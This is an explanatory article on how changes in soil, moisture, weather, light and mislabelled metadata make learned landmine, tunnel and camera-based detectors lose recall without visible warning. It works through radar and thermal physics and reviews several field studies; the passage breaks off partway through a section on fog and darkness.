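# How changed soil, weather and metadata make learned detectors lose accuracy without warning

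## What does it mean for a detector to fail silently?

A learned detector is a model trained on labelled examples to report whether, and usually where, a target is present in sensor data. Engineers build such detectors to find buried mines in radar recordings, missing people in drone footage and pedestrians in car camera images. The training data comes from particular places, times and instruments, and a detector can lose much of its accuracy when it is used in different soil, weather or light.

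A silent failure is a loss of accuracy that neither the detector's output nor its reported confidence reveals, unlike a loss that causes obvious false alarms. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, use the term for the most dangerous case, in which detectors "confidently return empty results despite objects present". A field that still holds mines may then pass as clear, because its map looks the same as the map of a safe field.

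### From a reading to an alarm

A detector turns raw data into a score and raises an alarm based on that score. *Unsupervised detection of underground tunnels in ground-penetrating radar using depth-restricted reconstruction scoring* (Junaid, Khan and Ahmed, 2026) describes a simple example, built to find the tunnels that thieves dig towards buried fuel pipelines. Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into the soil and records the echoes, which take longer to return from deeper objects. The researchers cut these recordings into square windows, each covering about 2.45 metres of survey line and the top 1.7 metres of soil, and trained a neural network to compress and rebuild windows from ground that held no tunnel. The network rebuilds familiar ground well but unfamiliar echoes badly, so they compared each new window with its rebuilt version. They calculated the score by averaging the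 largest 5% of the squared errors in the band of depths where a tunnel could lie. The detector raised an alarm if a window's score was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean score of normal ground. It flagged all 29 crossings of a tunnel that the team had dug for the test.

Most learned detectors also train on labelled examples of the target. Those that work on camera images draw a box around each candidate object and give each box a score. The last step is the same, in that the detector raises an alarm if the score is above a cut-off, or threshold, and otherwise reports nothing.

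Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real targets. The false-alarm rate is the share of target-free readings that raise an alarm. When targets are rare, a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still have very low precision. Evans, Temple and Nelson (2024), in *The Detection Problem*, cite field results for a handheld instrument that combines a metal detector with radar. Between 2006 and 2021, its metal detector gave 33.4 million signals in Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Kosovo, and the radar filtered out about 95% of them. Deminers investigated the remaining 1.8 million and found 56,907 mines, a precision of 3.13%, or 32 excavations for every mine.

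A detector in the field normally runs with a frozen threshold, a score cut-off chosen before deployment and not changed afterwards. Lowering the threshold recovers targets with weak scores but lets in more false alarms. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a test of detectors that look for people in drone images, copied the practice of freezing the threshold. It set each detector's threshold on clear-weather images, at the point with the best balance of precision and recall, and kept it through every simulated storm, fire and flood. This rule gave a threshold of 0.99 for one detector and 0.45 for another on the same photographs, so the same raw score can mean different things in different models.

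A frozen threshold can make a detector look worse than it is, because the targets may still stand out even though the cut-off is in the wrong place. For that reason Vinaykumar and Kamasani report mAP@50 (mean average precision) beside recall, since it does not depend on any single threshold. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the calculation. The evaluator ranks all predicted boxes from the highest score to the lowest. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, meaning the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least half. The evaluator then recalculates precision and recall at each step down the ranking and plots them as a curve. The area under that curve is the average precision for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over all classes. If recall collapses while mAP@50 stays high,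 a new threshold would repair much of the damage, but no threshold will do so if both collapse.

Many detectors present the score as a probability. A detector is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 70% should be correct (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025, *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*). According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), when conditions change, the stated confidence often becomes too high or too low.

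### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If x is the input (such as a radar window) and y is the answer (mine or no mine), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define shift as any difference in the joint distribution of x and y between training and use. They sort shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

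In covariate shift the inputs change, while the right answer for each input does not: P(x) moves and P(y | x), the probability of an answer given the input, stays. Suppose a team trained a detector on ground that was nine-tenths sand and one-tenth clay, and now takes it to a district with the opposite proportions. If a radar window shows which soil it comes from, and mines are equally common in both soils, a given window still means what it meant before. The detector just meets far more of the windows on which it had least practice. (Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term for problems in which the input causes the answer. A mine causes its echo, so the example follows the looser usage, which asks only that P(y | x) stay the same.)

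In label shift, which the same authors call prior probability shift, the frequency of targets changes, while mines and bare ground each look as they did before. A detector might go from a field with one mine per 1,000 readings to a field with one per 10,000. Recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, but precision falls to roughly a tenth of its previous value. Real frequencies vary widely. RAND's *$50 Million Effort Needed to Speed Removal of Deadly Landmines* (2003) counts 90,000 mines or explosives among 200 million items that deminers detected in Cambodia from 1992 to 1998, about one in 2,200. In the results that Evans and colleagues cite, the figure is about one in 590 metal-detector signals, though differences in instruments may explain part of the gap.

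In concept shift, the relation between input and target changes. A faint echo that nearly always came from a stone when the ground was dry may come from a plastic mine half the time once the ground is wet. Here the target causes the reading, so the formal definition is that P(x | y) changes while P(y) does not. There are as many mines as before, but they produce different echoes. Concept shift can be the hardest form of shift to notice. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which all the pictures stay the same but every "cat" becomes a "dog", so nobody could detect the change from the inputs alone.

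Wet soil can fall under several of these headings at once. Water changes the echo of bare ground, so the detector meets inputs unlike those in its training data. It also weakens the radar signal, which changes the probability that a given echo comes from a mine. If the team postpones the waterlogged hollows and surveys slopes that happen to have fewer mines, the frequency of targets changes at the same time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues only briefly discuss cases where both the readings and the frequency of targets change, which they found so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". They also thought these cases were rarer than the pure forms, but such mixtures seem to be ordinary on a minefield after rain.

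However, a shift in the data does not always worsen a model's performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) separates harmful shifts from harmless ones and finds that methods that track only changes in the data tend to raise false alarms over the latter.

The metadata about the ground can also become outdated or change format. Metadata are the recorded facts about a measurement other than the measurement itself, such as place, time, sensor, weather reading or soil type. After a night of rain, a form filled in the day before may still describe the soil as "dry". A software update may also start recording moisture as a fraction instead of a percentage, even though the soil hasn't changed.

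*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the world from changes in the pipeline that records it, and shows that the two can look identical in the data. Its example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity drops if people listen less, but also if a faulty database join fills the activity counts with zeros. The faulty join changes how recorded activity relates to leaving, even though people listen as much as before, so a recording fault looks like concept shift. The distinction matters when estimating a model's accuracy without fresh labels, because one standard method assumes that the population has changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, that method's estimates were off by 0.01 on average when listeners' behaviour had changed, and by 0.16 when the join had failed.

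Silent failure matters most for a preconditioned model, which its builders set up in advance for stated conditions. They may feed it metadata as inputs, choose among several models that each suit one condition, or tune it. Builders have many reasons to do this in mine detection. *AMLID* (2025), a landmine dataset of colour and thermal images for drone-based detection, lists several factors that change how much each camera contributes: the temperature difference between air and ground, the time of day, the light, the soil and the season.

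*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tests a modest version of preconditioning on road scenes, leaving the detector unchanged but giving it a separate threshold for each condition. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, above the 20% limit. Separate night thresholds met the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The scheme also needs a correct weather label at run time, and the paper's camera-based weather estimators failed to isolate fog. If the label is wrong, a preconditioned model adjusts to conditions that are not present.

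A detector's competence is the range of conditions in which tests have shown its error rate to be acceptable. A detector that nobody has tested in snow has no competence there yet, even if it might do well. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea, the "nominal operating regime", which is anchored in clean training images, whereas competence as defined here is based on evidence about errors.

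### A worked example

A hypothetical sensor gives one number for each patch of ground. Over bare ground, the number is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Over a target, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is the same. The detector reports a target when the number exceeds a threshold of 1, halfway between the means. It detects 84% of targets (its recall) and wrongly reports a target on 16% of bare patches (its false-alarm rate).

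Now suppose rain weakens the target readings, so that their mean drops from 2 to 0.5, but leaves the background readings unchanged. The frozen threshold is now above the average target reading, and recall falls to 31%.

The alarm count gives almost no hint of this. If one reading in 1,000 is a target, 15.93% of all readings raised an alarm before the rain and 15.88% do so after it. These are the expected counts for 100,000 readings, with a further case in the last column:

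| | Dry ground, 100 targets | After rain, 100 targets | Dry ground, 37 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 84 | 31 | 31 |
| Targets missed | 16 | 69 | 6 |
| False alarms | 15,850 | 15,850 | 15,860 |
| All alarms | 15,934 | 15,881 | 15,891 |

Rain removes 53 of nearly 16,000 alarms, but two surveys of the same dry ground would often differ by 100 or more by chance alone.

An operator who digs at every alarm has more evidence, since the number of finds drops from 84 to 31. But dry ground with only 37 targets also yields 31 finds and nearly the same number of alarms. The operator therefore cannot tell from the counts whether the detector has weakened (concept shift) or the field has fewer mines (label shift), even though the first case leaves 69 mines in the soil and the second leaves 6.

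Changing the threshold would not restore the detector's accuracy either. To get back to 84% recall, the operator would have to lower the threshold to −0.5, and 69% of background readings would then raise an alarm. The two curves now overlap too much for any threshold to separate them well.

Stated confidence is no better a guide. Suppose targets and background are equally common, so that the prior odds are even. The chance of a target at a reading x then depends only on the relative height of the two curves at x:

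- before the rain: 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 2x))
- after the rain: 1 / (1 + e^(0.125 − 0.5x))

Before the rain, the model was perfectly calibrated. Afterward, the correct chance of a target at a reading of −1 is 35%, but the model still gives 2% because it applies the old formula to the same reading. At a reading of 3, it gives 98% when the correct figure is 80%. Neural networks have further reasons for overconfidence, but the change after the rain is enough to cause errors this large.

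The example assumes that the model gives a probability for every patch, including the empty-looking ones. Many detectors don't, which makes their failures harder for an operator to notice. The example also assumes that rain leaves the background unchanged. Real rain usually changes the background too, and a monitor might at least detect that change.

### Why a miss is quieter than a false alarm

A detector fails silently when it misses a target, because nobody goes to check the spot. A false alarm is discovered when a deminer digs there and finds a root or a piece of scrap. When Junaid and colleagues tested their tunnel detector on two plots it had not trained on, the false alarm rate stayed at 1.6% on ground like the original and reached 9.3% on irrigated soil. They could count false alarms because they had data they knew came from normal ground, but they could not count misses on the new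 plots. The irrigated plot also had a tunnel under it, but that tunnel was deeper than the first one and left no clear trace in the radar images.

The mine-clearance results that Evans and colleagues cite are one-sided in the same way. They record what deminers found beneath the 1.8 million signals they investigated, but not how many mines lay beneath the more than 31 million that the radar rejected. A missed mine may be discovered only when it injures someone. RAND attributes more than a quarter of accidents among deminers to missed mines.

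Detectors that draw boxes around objects assign confidence only to those boxes. A missed object has no box and therefore no confidence score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. Riedlinger and colleagues add that conventional detectors do not compute the probability that an area without boxes is really empty. A detector can therefore be perfectly calibrated on the alarms it raises and still miss most of the targets.

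A human operator watching the screen is only a partial safeguard. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that the boxes a detector still drew in bad conditions were mostly on the person, so the remaining detections look normal. An operator can spot a misplaced box, but when no boxes appear on a night flight, they cannot tell from the feed whether the hillside is empty or the detector has stopped finding people.

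## What do landmine and buried-object detectors lose on new ground?

Soil can cause a learned mine detector to miss a mine in two ways. Wet clay may absorb so much of a radar pulse that hardly any echo returns, leaving even a perfectly trained model with nothing to detect. Other soils return a strong echo, but it looks unlike the echoes in the training data, so the model misses it. More varied training data can help with the second problem but not the first. Field tests usually measure both losses together, so it helps to start with how soil changes the signal.

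### What sun and rain do to a thermal image

A thermal infrared camera measures heat radiation from the ground's surface, so it reveals a buried object only if the object changes the surface above it. Heat flows into the ground during the day and back out at night. A buried plastic case conducts and stores heat differently from the soil it replaced, so the soil above it warms and cools at a different rate from the soil beside it. At some hours the two patches reach the same temperature and the contrast vanishes.

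The daily temperature swing in soil shrinks to 37% of its surface size at the damping depth d = √(2κ/ω), where κ is the soil's thermal diffusivity and ω is the angular frequency of a 24-hour cycle. With κ at 0.5 square millimetres per second, a plausible value for soil, d is about 12 cm. Because the heat has to reach the object and the disturbance has to travel back up, the contrast at the surface shrinks roughly as e^(−2z/d) for an object at depth z. This factor is 43% at 5 cm and 8% at 15 cm.

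*Modernizing Environmental Signature Physics for Target Detection* (Clausen, Felt and colleagues, 2022), a US Army engineering report, explains that digging changes the density of the soil and brings fine particles to the surface. Researchers now generally attribute the thermal signature more to this disturbance than to the buried object itself. The surface effect lasts for weeks, so a model trained on freshly buried test objects may learn a cue that a ten-year-old minefield no longer has.

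Bright sun can raise both recall and false alarms. It drives more heat into the ground and enlarges the thermal contrast. At the Army's test plot in Hanover, New Hampshire, deeply buried objects became easily visible when incoming sunlight exceeded 900 watts per square metre. But the sun also heats rough, dense and damp patches of soil differently, and a detector can mistake any of them for a target. The warm and cold spots at Hanover shifted with no consistent pattern, and the same ground looked different at the same hour on two days with identical conditions.

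In a later phase, the team dug out the soil, mixed it until it was uniform and packed it back in layers. This greatly reduced the small-scale temperature differences and made the data easier to analyse. Real minefields are less uniform, so a model trained on such a plot would have to handle much more clutter elsewhere.

Rain reduces thermal contrast in several ways. Clouds block the sunlight that creates it, water brings neighbouring patches of ground closer to the same temperature, and evaporation uses up heat that would have warmed the soil. Rain also separates silt from coarser grains at the surface, which may blur the trace of digging. The effect of water left in the soil is harder to predict. Damp soil conducts heat better than dry soil, and a buried object disturbs the movement of both water and heat, so the ground above it may dry faster or slower than the ground around it. One study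 that Clausen and colleagues review found that water content affects thermal signatures, but not in a measurable linear way.

A thermal detector therefore depends heavily on the time of day and the weather in which its builders collected their images. Malizia, Hasselmann and colleagues (2025) see potential in thermal cameras only "under certain environmental conditions" and note that labelled thermal images are scarce (*PFM-1 Landmine Detection in Vegetation Using Thermal Imaging with Limited Training Data*). This dependence is one reason engineers have tried giving detectors soil and weather readings as extra inputs.

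### Why wet soil can help radar or blind it

Ground-penetrating radar depends on permittivity, a measure of how strongly a material polarises in an electric field. Its value relative to empty space, written as ε, is about 4 for dry sand and about 80 for liquid water, so the permittivity of soil depends mainly on how much water it holds.

Permittivity sets the speed of the radar wave, which is the speed of light divided by √ε. It also sets how much of the wave bounces back from an object. When a wave meets a flat boundary head-on, the reflected share of its amplitude is

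r = (√ε1 − √ε2) / (√ε1 + √ε2)

where ε1 belongs to the soil and ε2 to the object. Take a plastic mine case with ε = 3. In dry sand with ε = 4 the result is (2 − 1.73) / (2 + 1.73), or about 0.07. In wet soil with ε = 20 it is (4.47 − 1.73) / (4.47 + 1.73), or about 0.44. Plastic and dry sand are nearly alike to a radar wave, whereas plastic in wet soil stands out, and its reflection is six times as strong.

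| | Dry sand (ε = 4) | Wet soil (ε = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Wave speed | 15 cm per nanosecond | 6.7 cm per nanosecond |
| Delay of an echo from 10 cm down | 1.3 nanoseconds | 3.0 nanoseconds |
| Reflection from plastic (ε = 3) | +0.07 | +0.44 |
| Reflection from a stone (ε = 6) | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Amplitude left after crossing the surface twice | 89% | 60% |

Reflection at the surface of the wet soil reduces this advantage. If the antenna hangs above the ground, the pulse crosses the surface twice, going down and coming back, and a wet surface reflects more of it each time. After that loss, the echo from the mine in wet soil still has about four times the amplitude of the echo in dry sand (12 decibels more).

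The soil then absorbs part of the wave. Absorption by electrical conduction is about 1,640 × σ/√ε decibels per metre, where σ is the conductivity in siemens per metre. The wave travels 20 cm to reach a mine 10 cm down and return. In wet sand with a conductivity of 0.01, it loses less than 1 decibel over that distance, so the mine is easier to detect than in dry sand. In wet clay with a conductivity of 0.2, it loses about 15 decibels, which more than cancels the gain. For a mine 20 cm down in the same clay, it loses 29 decibels, and the echo may sink below the noise. These are minimum losses, because water absorbs more at high radar frequencies.

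Field measurements also show that the effect of moisture depends on the soil. Clausen and colleagues cite work from 2004 in which added moisture could improve the detection of nonmetallic objects in sand and silt, because it increased the contrast. In clay, the added water increased absorption and made detection harder. A monitor that warned of worse detection whenever it rained would therefore be wrong in some soils.

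A stronger echo doesn't guarantee that a learned detector will recognise it. In dry sand, the stone in the table reflects slightly more strongly than the plastic, and its echo has the opposite sign: where the radar trace of one swings up, the other swings down. A model trained there could learn to tell mines from stones by the sign. In wet soil both echoes have the same sign, so the rule would turn every such stone into a false alarm, even though the mine now gives the stronger echo. This is concept shift in the sense of the previous section, since the same kind of echo no longer points to the same kind of object. (The formula describes a flat boundary between thick materials. A real mine is small, and the reflections from its top and bottom overlap, so actual echoes are messier.)

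The echo also changes shape. As the antenna passes over a mine, the distance between them shrinks and then grows, so the echo forms an arch in the recording. For an antenna at the surface, the delay is 2√(z² + x²)/v, where z is the depth, x the horizontal distance and v the wave speed. Going from dry sand (ε = 4) to wet soil (ε = 20) stretches the whole arch by a factor of 2.2 in time. The echo from a mine 10 cm down in the wet soil arrives as late as one from an object 22 cm down in the dry sand. A recording long enough to show 45 cm of dry sand shows only the top 20 cm of wet soil, and anything deeper is missing from the data.

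### When the radar rejects more mines

Uneven soil also causes problems. In *The influence of soil properties on landmine detection*, published by the optics society SPIE, Kazunori Takahashi and two colleagues measured four soils and compared the results with blind tests. Operators searched test lanes for buried mines and scrap with a metal detector, then used radar to decide which signals to dismiss.

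The hardest soil for the radar was a stony forest soil whose permittivity varied greatly from place to place. Laterite, an iron-rich red clay loam, had high permittivity but was only moderately difficult. A mixture of coarse sand and magnetite was easy for the radar because its permittivity was low and very even. The metal detector, which responds mainly to magnetic properties, performed worst in laterite and best in the stony forest soil. The name of a soil alone is therefore little help in predicting how a particular detector will perform.

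The radar cut the metal detector's false alarms by nearly the same share in all four soils, but the more difficult the soil, the more real mines it wrongly dismissed. An operator who judged the radar by how much scrap it filtered out would have noticed little difference between the soils. People made the decisions in these tests, and the researchers describe their ranking of soils as qualitative, so the result doesn't give an error rate for a learned detector.

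### New lanes on familiar sites

*A Large-Scale Multi-Institutional Evaluation of Advanced Discrimination Algorithms for Buried Threat Detection* (Malof, Reichman and colleagues, 2018) reports an unusually large comparison of learned radar detectors, involving four universities and the company Chemring. A vehicle with a row of radar antennas on its front drove along 13 test lanes at two American sites, one temperate and one arid. It scanned about 120,000 square metres in 90 passes and went over buried threats 4,552 times.

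The detectors worked in two stages. A fast screening program first flagged places with unusually strong or arch-shaped echoes. A learned model then used a small cube of radar data around each place to score how likely it was to hold a threat. An alarm counted as correct if it lay within 25 cm of a real threat. The model never scored threats that the screening program missed, so a change in soil that weakened the screening would have lowered recall however good the model was.

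The team trained each model on 12 lanes, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this until every lane had served as the test. This is stricter than a random split. The vehicle passed over most threats several times (there were only 659 separate objects), so a random split would have put passes over the same object in both training and test data.

But each test left out only one lane, so the training data always included other lanes from the same site. When the test lane was temperate, the model trained on the other six temperate lanes and all six arid ones. When it was arid, the model trained on the other five arid lanes and all seven temperate ones. The results therefore measure how well a detector works on a new lane at a familiar site. They don't measure how much accuracy a demining team would lose in a new country.

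The researchers also pooled the scores from all lanes into one curve of detections against false alarms, which hides differences between the sites. About 74% of the passes over threats came from the temperate site, but 60% of the scanned area, where false alarms arise, came from the arid one. A model that did well at one site and badly at the other could still produce a respectable curve. The team also removed the false-alarm rates from its graphs to protect the proprietary system, so readers can compare the algorithms with each other but can't see how well any of them would do in the field.

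A team could run a harder test on the same recordings by training on one site and testing on the other. The frequency of threats would then change along with the soil. The temperate lanes had one threat encounter per 14 square metres and the arid lanes one per 61, a roughly fourfold label shift. A fair test would therefore compare recall at an equal number of false alarms per square metre.

The screening program had some protection against changing ground. It rescaled each reading by the average and spread of its neighbours, so that a generally brighter background would not set off alarms everywhere. It also subtracted the average across the row of antennas, because different panels of the same array gave slightly different signals. Both steps correct the level of the background, but not an arch that wet soil has stretched or an echo that has changed sign.

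The second correction also suggests that a detector may lose accuracy with a different radar. Panels on one vehicle differ enough to need adjustment, and an instrument with another pulse shape or frequency range will differ more. A model may have learned the pulse of its own antenna along with the echoes of mines. The five-institution comparison can't measure this loss, because one radar system made all the recordings.

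The tunnel detector in the previous section was tested on new ground, but its misses could not be counted there. Neither test therefore gives the recall of a radar detector trained at one site and used at another, which a demining team would most need to know.

### From Italy to the United States

Ordinary colour cameras find only mines that lie in view, but studies that use them measure the loss of accuracy in a new place much better. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) trained 35 detector configurations on images from Italy and tested them on images from Italy and the United States. The images are video frames from a ground robot and show harmless stand-ins for two small mines, the PFM-1 ("butterfly") and the PMA-2 ("starfish").

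The Italian frames show grass and gravel in sun, cloud and shadow. The American frames differ in vegetation, slope, camera angle and distance, and some of the stand-ins differ in size and colour. The team trained the detectors on 22,756 Italian frames and tested them on 3,743 other Italian frames and 4,436 American ones. For each detector, it chose the score threshold that best balanced precision and recall on a separate set of Italian frames, then used the same threshold for the tests in both countries.

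Every configuration did worse in the United States. These six show the range:

| Detector | mAP@50, Italy → US | Recall, Italy → US | Precision, Italy → US |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 → 0.470 | 0.847 → 0.397 | 0.918 → 0.459 |
| YOLO11-Large | 0.906 → 0.529 | 0.843 → 0.430 | 0.900 → 0.537 |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 0.788 → 0.187 | 0.702 → 0.184 | 0.928 → 0.540 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 0.779 → 0.449 | 0.764 → 0.361 | 0.911 → 0.978 |
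| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 → 0.746 | 0.785 → 0.575 | 0.901 → 0.859 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 → 0.799 | 0.805 → 0.675 | 0.932 → 0.883 |

YOLOv12-Small had the best mAP@50 of the 35 configurations in Italy, but it missed six in ten mines in the United States. RF-DETR-Large ranked 18th in Italy and was the best in the United States by a clear margin, though it still missed about a third of the mines. A team that chose its detector by the Italian scores would have missed nearly twice as many mines in the American frames as a team that chose RF-DETR-Large. Of the 35 configurations, 31 found fewer than half of the mines in those frames.

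Changing the threshold would not have fixed most of these detectors. YOLOv12-Small's mAP@50 fell sharply along with its recall. RF-DETR-Large lost 13 points of recall but only 8 points of mAP@50, so a lower threshold might recover some of its missed mines.

A detector can miss many more mines on new ground without any drop in precision. D-FINE-XLarge found 76% of the mines in the Italian test frames and 36% in the American ones, while its precision rose from 91% to 98%. Someone who checked only its alarms would have concluded that it worked better in the United States. Its precision there may also be higher than it would be on a real survey, because about 81% of the American frames contain a mine, compared with 27% of the Italian test frames. Recall is therefore the safer figure to compare.

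Pretraining alone doesn't explain the robustness of RF-DETR-Large. Its image-processing core, DINOv2, learned general visual features from unlabelled images before the detector was trained to find mines. But the smaller version of the same detector, with a smaller DINOv2 core, reached only 0.600 mAP@50 in the United States, while the older Faster R-CNN, which has no such core, reached 0.723 and 0.746. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking either. Among the five sizes of YOLOv12, the medium one did best in the United States, and the second largest did worse than the small one. The researchers ran each configuration with a single random seed, so some differences between neighbouring results may be luck. They don't claim to know which part of a design makes it robust.

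The study also doesn't show which difference between the countries made the detectors less accurate, because terrain, plants, light, camera angle and the mines' appearance all changed together. To find the cause, a team would have to change one condition at a time. The study measures the loss for one particular move, and a move from Italian gravel to Cambodian laterite might cause a larger or smaller loss.

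### When the labels are wrong

Inconsistent labels caused some of the apparent accuracy loss in an earlier version of this dataset. Its files used 0 for butterfly mines and 1 for starfish mines in the Italian frames, but the reverse in the American ones. If a detector drew a perfect box around an American butterfly mine and named it correctly, the scoring program counted an error. This is the same kind of label swap as in the previous section's example, where every cat becomes a dog, but here it was caused by a clerical error.

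Lekhak and colleagues measured the effect with five sizes of the detector YOLOv8. They took the predictions that the models had already made and graded them again with the American numbers corrected. They also relabelled all the images by hand and trained the models afresh. The mean mAP@50 scores were:

| Labels | Italy | United States | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.4% | 10.1% | 59.3 points |
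| Original, American class numbers corrected | 69.4% | 35.0% | 34.4 points |
| Fully revised, models retrained | 87.5% | 42.9% | 44.6 points |

Correcting the swapped numbers recovered about 25 points without any change to the detectors. The original figures had made the models look almost useless in the United States.

In the last row, however, the loss grew again after the full revision. The original Italian labels had left out many visible mines and put boxes around empty ground. Measured against the revised labels, the original ones included only 51% of the mines, and only 62% of their boxes were correct. These errors had lowered the Italian scores, which hid part of the drop. With better labels, the models improved a great deal in Italy and less in the United States. Label errors can exaggerate a loss or hide it, and this dataset had both kinds.

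Changing only the labels changed the models' scores. The models trained on revised labels scored 87.5% on the Italian test frames, but the same detections scored 43.0% against the original labels. That difference is as large as the real loss between the two countries. A team that gets a bad result in a new place therefore has good reason to check a sample of its labels by hand before blaming the ground.

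### One mine in new places

A second study of the butterfly mine found an even steeper drop. In *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines*, Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin (2026) trained several variants of the detector YOLOv11 and reported recall of 76–88% on validation images but only 14–24% on a separately collected set. Precision fell much less, from 78–91% to 74–80%.

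Suppose a detector finds 14 of the 100 mines in view, with a precision of 80%. It raises 17 or 18 alarms, and all but three or four are real mines. A team that checks these alarms has good reason to trust the detector, even though 86 mines remain undetected.

According to *Detecting plastic butterfly landmines from the air*, a summary of the study by the security firm Red Sky Alliance, the researchers used drones and smartphones to take more than 5,800 pictures of an inert mine on a university campus. The mine lay on bare ground, gravel, short grass, plant litter and light snow. The validation images came from the same campaign and shared their places, cameras and mine with the training images, so high scores on them are unsurprising. The separate set came from places and cameras that did not appear in the training images.

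The separate set contained 3D-printed replicas as well as the inert mine, but the replicas seem to explain little of the gap. *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the model did slightly better on the replicas than on the inert mine, and Red Sky Alliance says that it detected them at least as well. Most of the gap probably comes from the new places, cameras and viewing conditions.

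Detection was better on replicas than on inert mines, but the size of the gap is unclear. Rock-Torcivia gives precision, recall and mAP of 75% to 80% for replicas and 60% to 70% for inert mines. These recall figures can't come from the same images and threshold as the overall recall of 14% to 24%, because an overall recall can't be lower than the lowest recall among its parts.

The accounts also differ on the training data. Binghamton University (2026), where the researchers work, says they trained the models on both replicas and inert mines, whereas the other accounts mention replicas only in the testing. If the university is right, the replicas were not new to the models, and the setting must explain even more of the loss.

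Two variants of the model show how poorly results on familiar images predicted performance elsewhere. Rock-Torcivia reports that one was trained only on images of the mine, while the other was also trained on COCO, a large public collection of images of everyday objects. On familiar images, the mine-only variant had 57% precision and 93% recall, and the COCO variant had 94% precision and 85% recall. Most engineers would have chosen the COCO variant. On the new images, it found 14% of the mines with 80% precision, while the mine-only variant found 24% with 74% precision.

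In both the study and SULAND_v2, the detectors missed more than half of the targets in the new setting. These results support each other because different teams obtained them with the same type of mine and closely related detectors. In SULAND_v2, the five sizes of YOLO11 found at least 81% of the mines in Italy but 28% to 43% of the American mines. The exact losses differ between the two studies, as expected with different images and thresholds.

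Even such low recall may be enough for a first survey to find out whether an area is mined. Butterfly mines fall in large numbers. If 20 lie in a field and the detector has a 14% chance of finding each one, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Karwandyar and colleagues therefore map where detections cluster. Red Sky Alliance puts the average position error at about 1.75 metres.

However, the calculation assumes that misses are independent, which tends not to hold under distribution shift. If tall grass or an unfamiliar camera makes the model miss one mine, it will probably miss the others in the same field too, and may report no mines at all. A map with no detections is therefore weak evidence that a field is safe, even though a cluster of detections is good evidence that a field is dangerous.

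*Applying deep learning to automate UAV-based detection of scatterable landmines* (2020), by Baur and colleagues, reported an early case of this drop. It used the detector Faster R-CNN to find butterfly mines in drone images. According to Lekhak and colleagues, the detector's accuracy was 99.3% on a test set only partly withheld from training and 71.5% on one completely withheld. The study used just 183 cropped images, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the drop of about 28 points came from moving to completely withheld data, the same change that later studies made on a larger scale.

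Baur and colleagues also found that detection got worse when soil partly buried the mines or plants covered them. Some of that loss would happen whatever the model had learned. Leaves that hide half of a mine remove half of its image, just as wet clay removes the radar echo, and training on pictures of other meadows can't restore it. Those pictures can still help the model detect half-visible mines if it has so far seen only whole ones. A survey in early spring, before the plants grow up, might help more than extra training pictures.

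## What do weather, darkness and season cost detectors that use cameras?

Fog, smoke and darkness change the light that reaches a camera. More varied training can't recover light that never reached the lens, just as it can't recover radar echoes lost in wet clay. Simple optical models show how much of the image remains.

### How haze and darkness change an image

The standard model of haze, which goes back to work by Harald Koschmieder in 1924, treats each pixel as a mixture of two colours:

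I = Jt + A(1 − t)

I is the light the camera records at the pixel, and J is the light it would have recorded from the same object in clear air. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that gets through the haze. A is the airlight, the colour of the haze, which comes from surrounding light that droplets or particles scatter towards the camera.

Suppose a person has a brightness of 0.3, the grass around them 0.5 and the haze 0.8. With t at 0.25, the camera records 0.675 for the person and 0.725 for the grass. Because the haze adds the same amount to both, the difference between them shrinks to exactly a quarter of its original size, from 0.20 to 0.05. Software given t and A could restore the original contrast, but it would also make the camera's noise four times as strong.

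In even haze, an object's contrast falls exponentially with distance. The fraction that remains is t = e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β measures how strongly the haze scatters light. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets β to 0.06 per metre for its densest simulated fog. An object 10 metres away then keeps 55% of its contrast, and one 50 metres away keeps 5%. A car's camera therefore loses distant objects first. A drone's camera pointing straight down is roughly the same distance from everything below it, so it loses contrast across the whole picture.

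Bad weather can also increase the distance at which a detector needs to work. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate that, with a one-second reaction time, a car travelling at 48 km/h needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. In the densest fog described above, a stop sign keeps 21% of its contrast at 26 metres but less than 5% at 51 metres. In the paper's own tests of stop-sign detection, which were mostly simulated, fog and a low sun had the greatest effect.

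Darkness makes an image noisier as well as dimmer. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N of them on average, the count varies by about √N. For a pixel that collects 10,000 photons, that is 100, or 1%. Photographers measure a loss of light in stops, and each stop halves the light. After a loss of 4.5 stops, the same pixel collects about 450 photons, and the count varies by about 21, or nearly 5%.

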